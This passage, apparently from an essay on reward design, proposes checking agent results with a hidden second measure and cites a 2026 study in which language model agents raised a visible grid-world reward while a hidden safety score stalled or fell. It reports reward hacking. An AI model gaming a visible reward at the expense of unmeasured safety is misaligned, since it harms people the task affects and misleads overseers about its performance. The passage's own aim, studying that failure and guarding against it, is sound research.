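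One remedy is to check the result with a second measure that the search never uses. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this in grid worlds where the agent sees one reward and the experimenters record a hidden safety score. Training reliably raised the visible reward, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The agents were language models and people designed the rewards, so the result doesn't show how often model-written rewards fail this way. For the coffee task, a hidden measure could record how close the cup came to every object on the table, including those that neither the language model nor the designer thought to protect.
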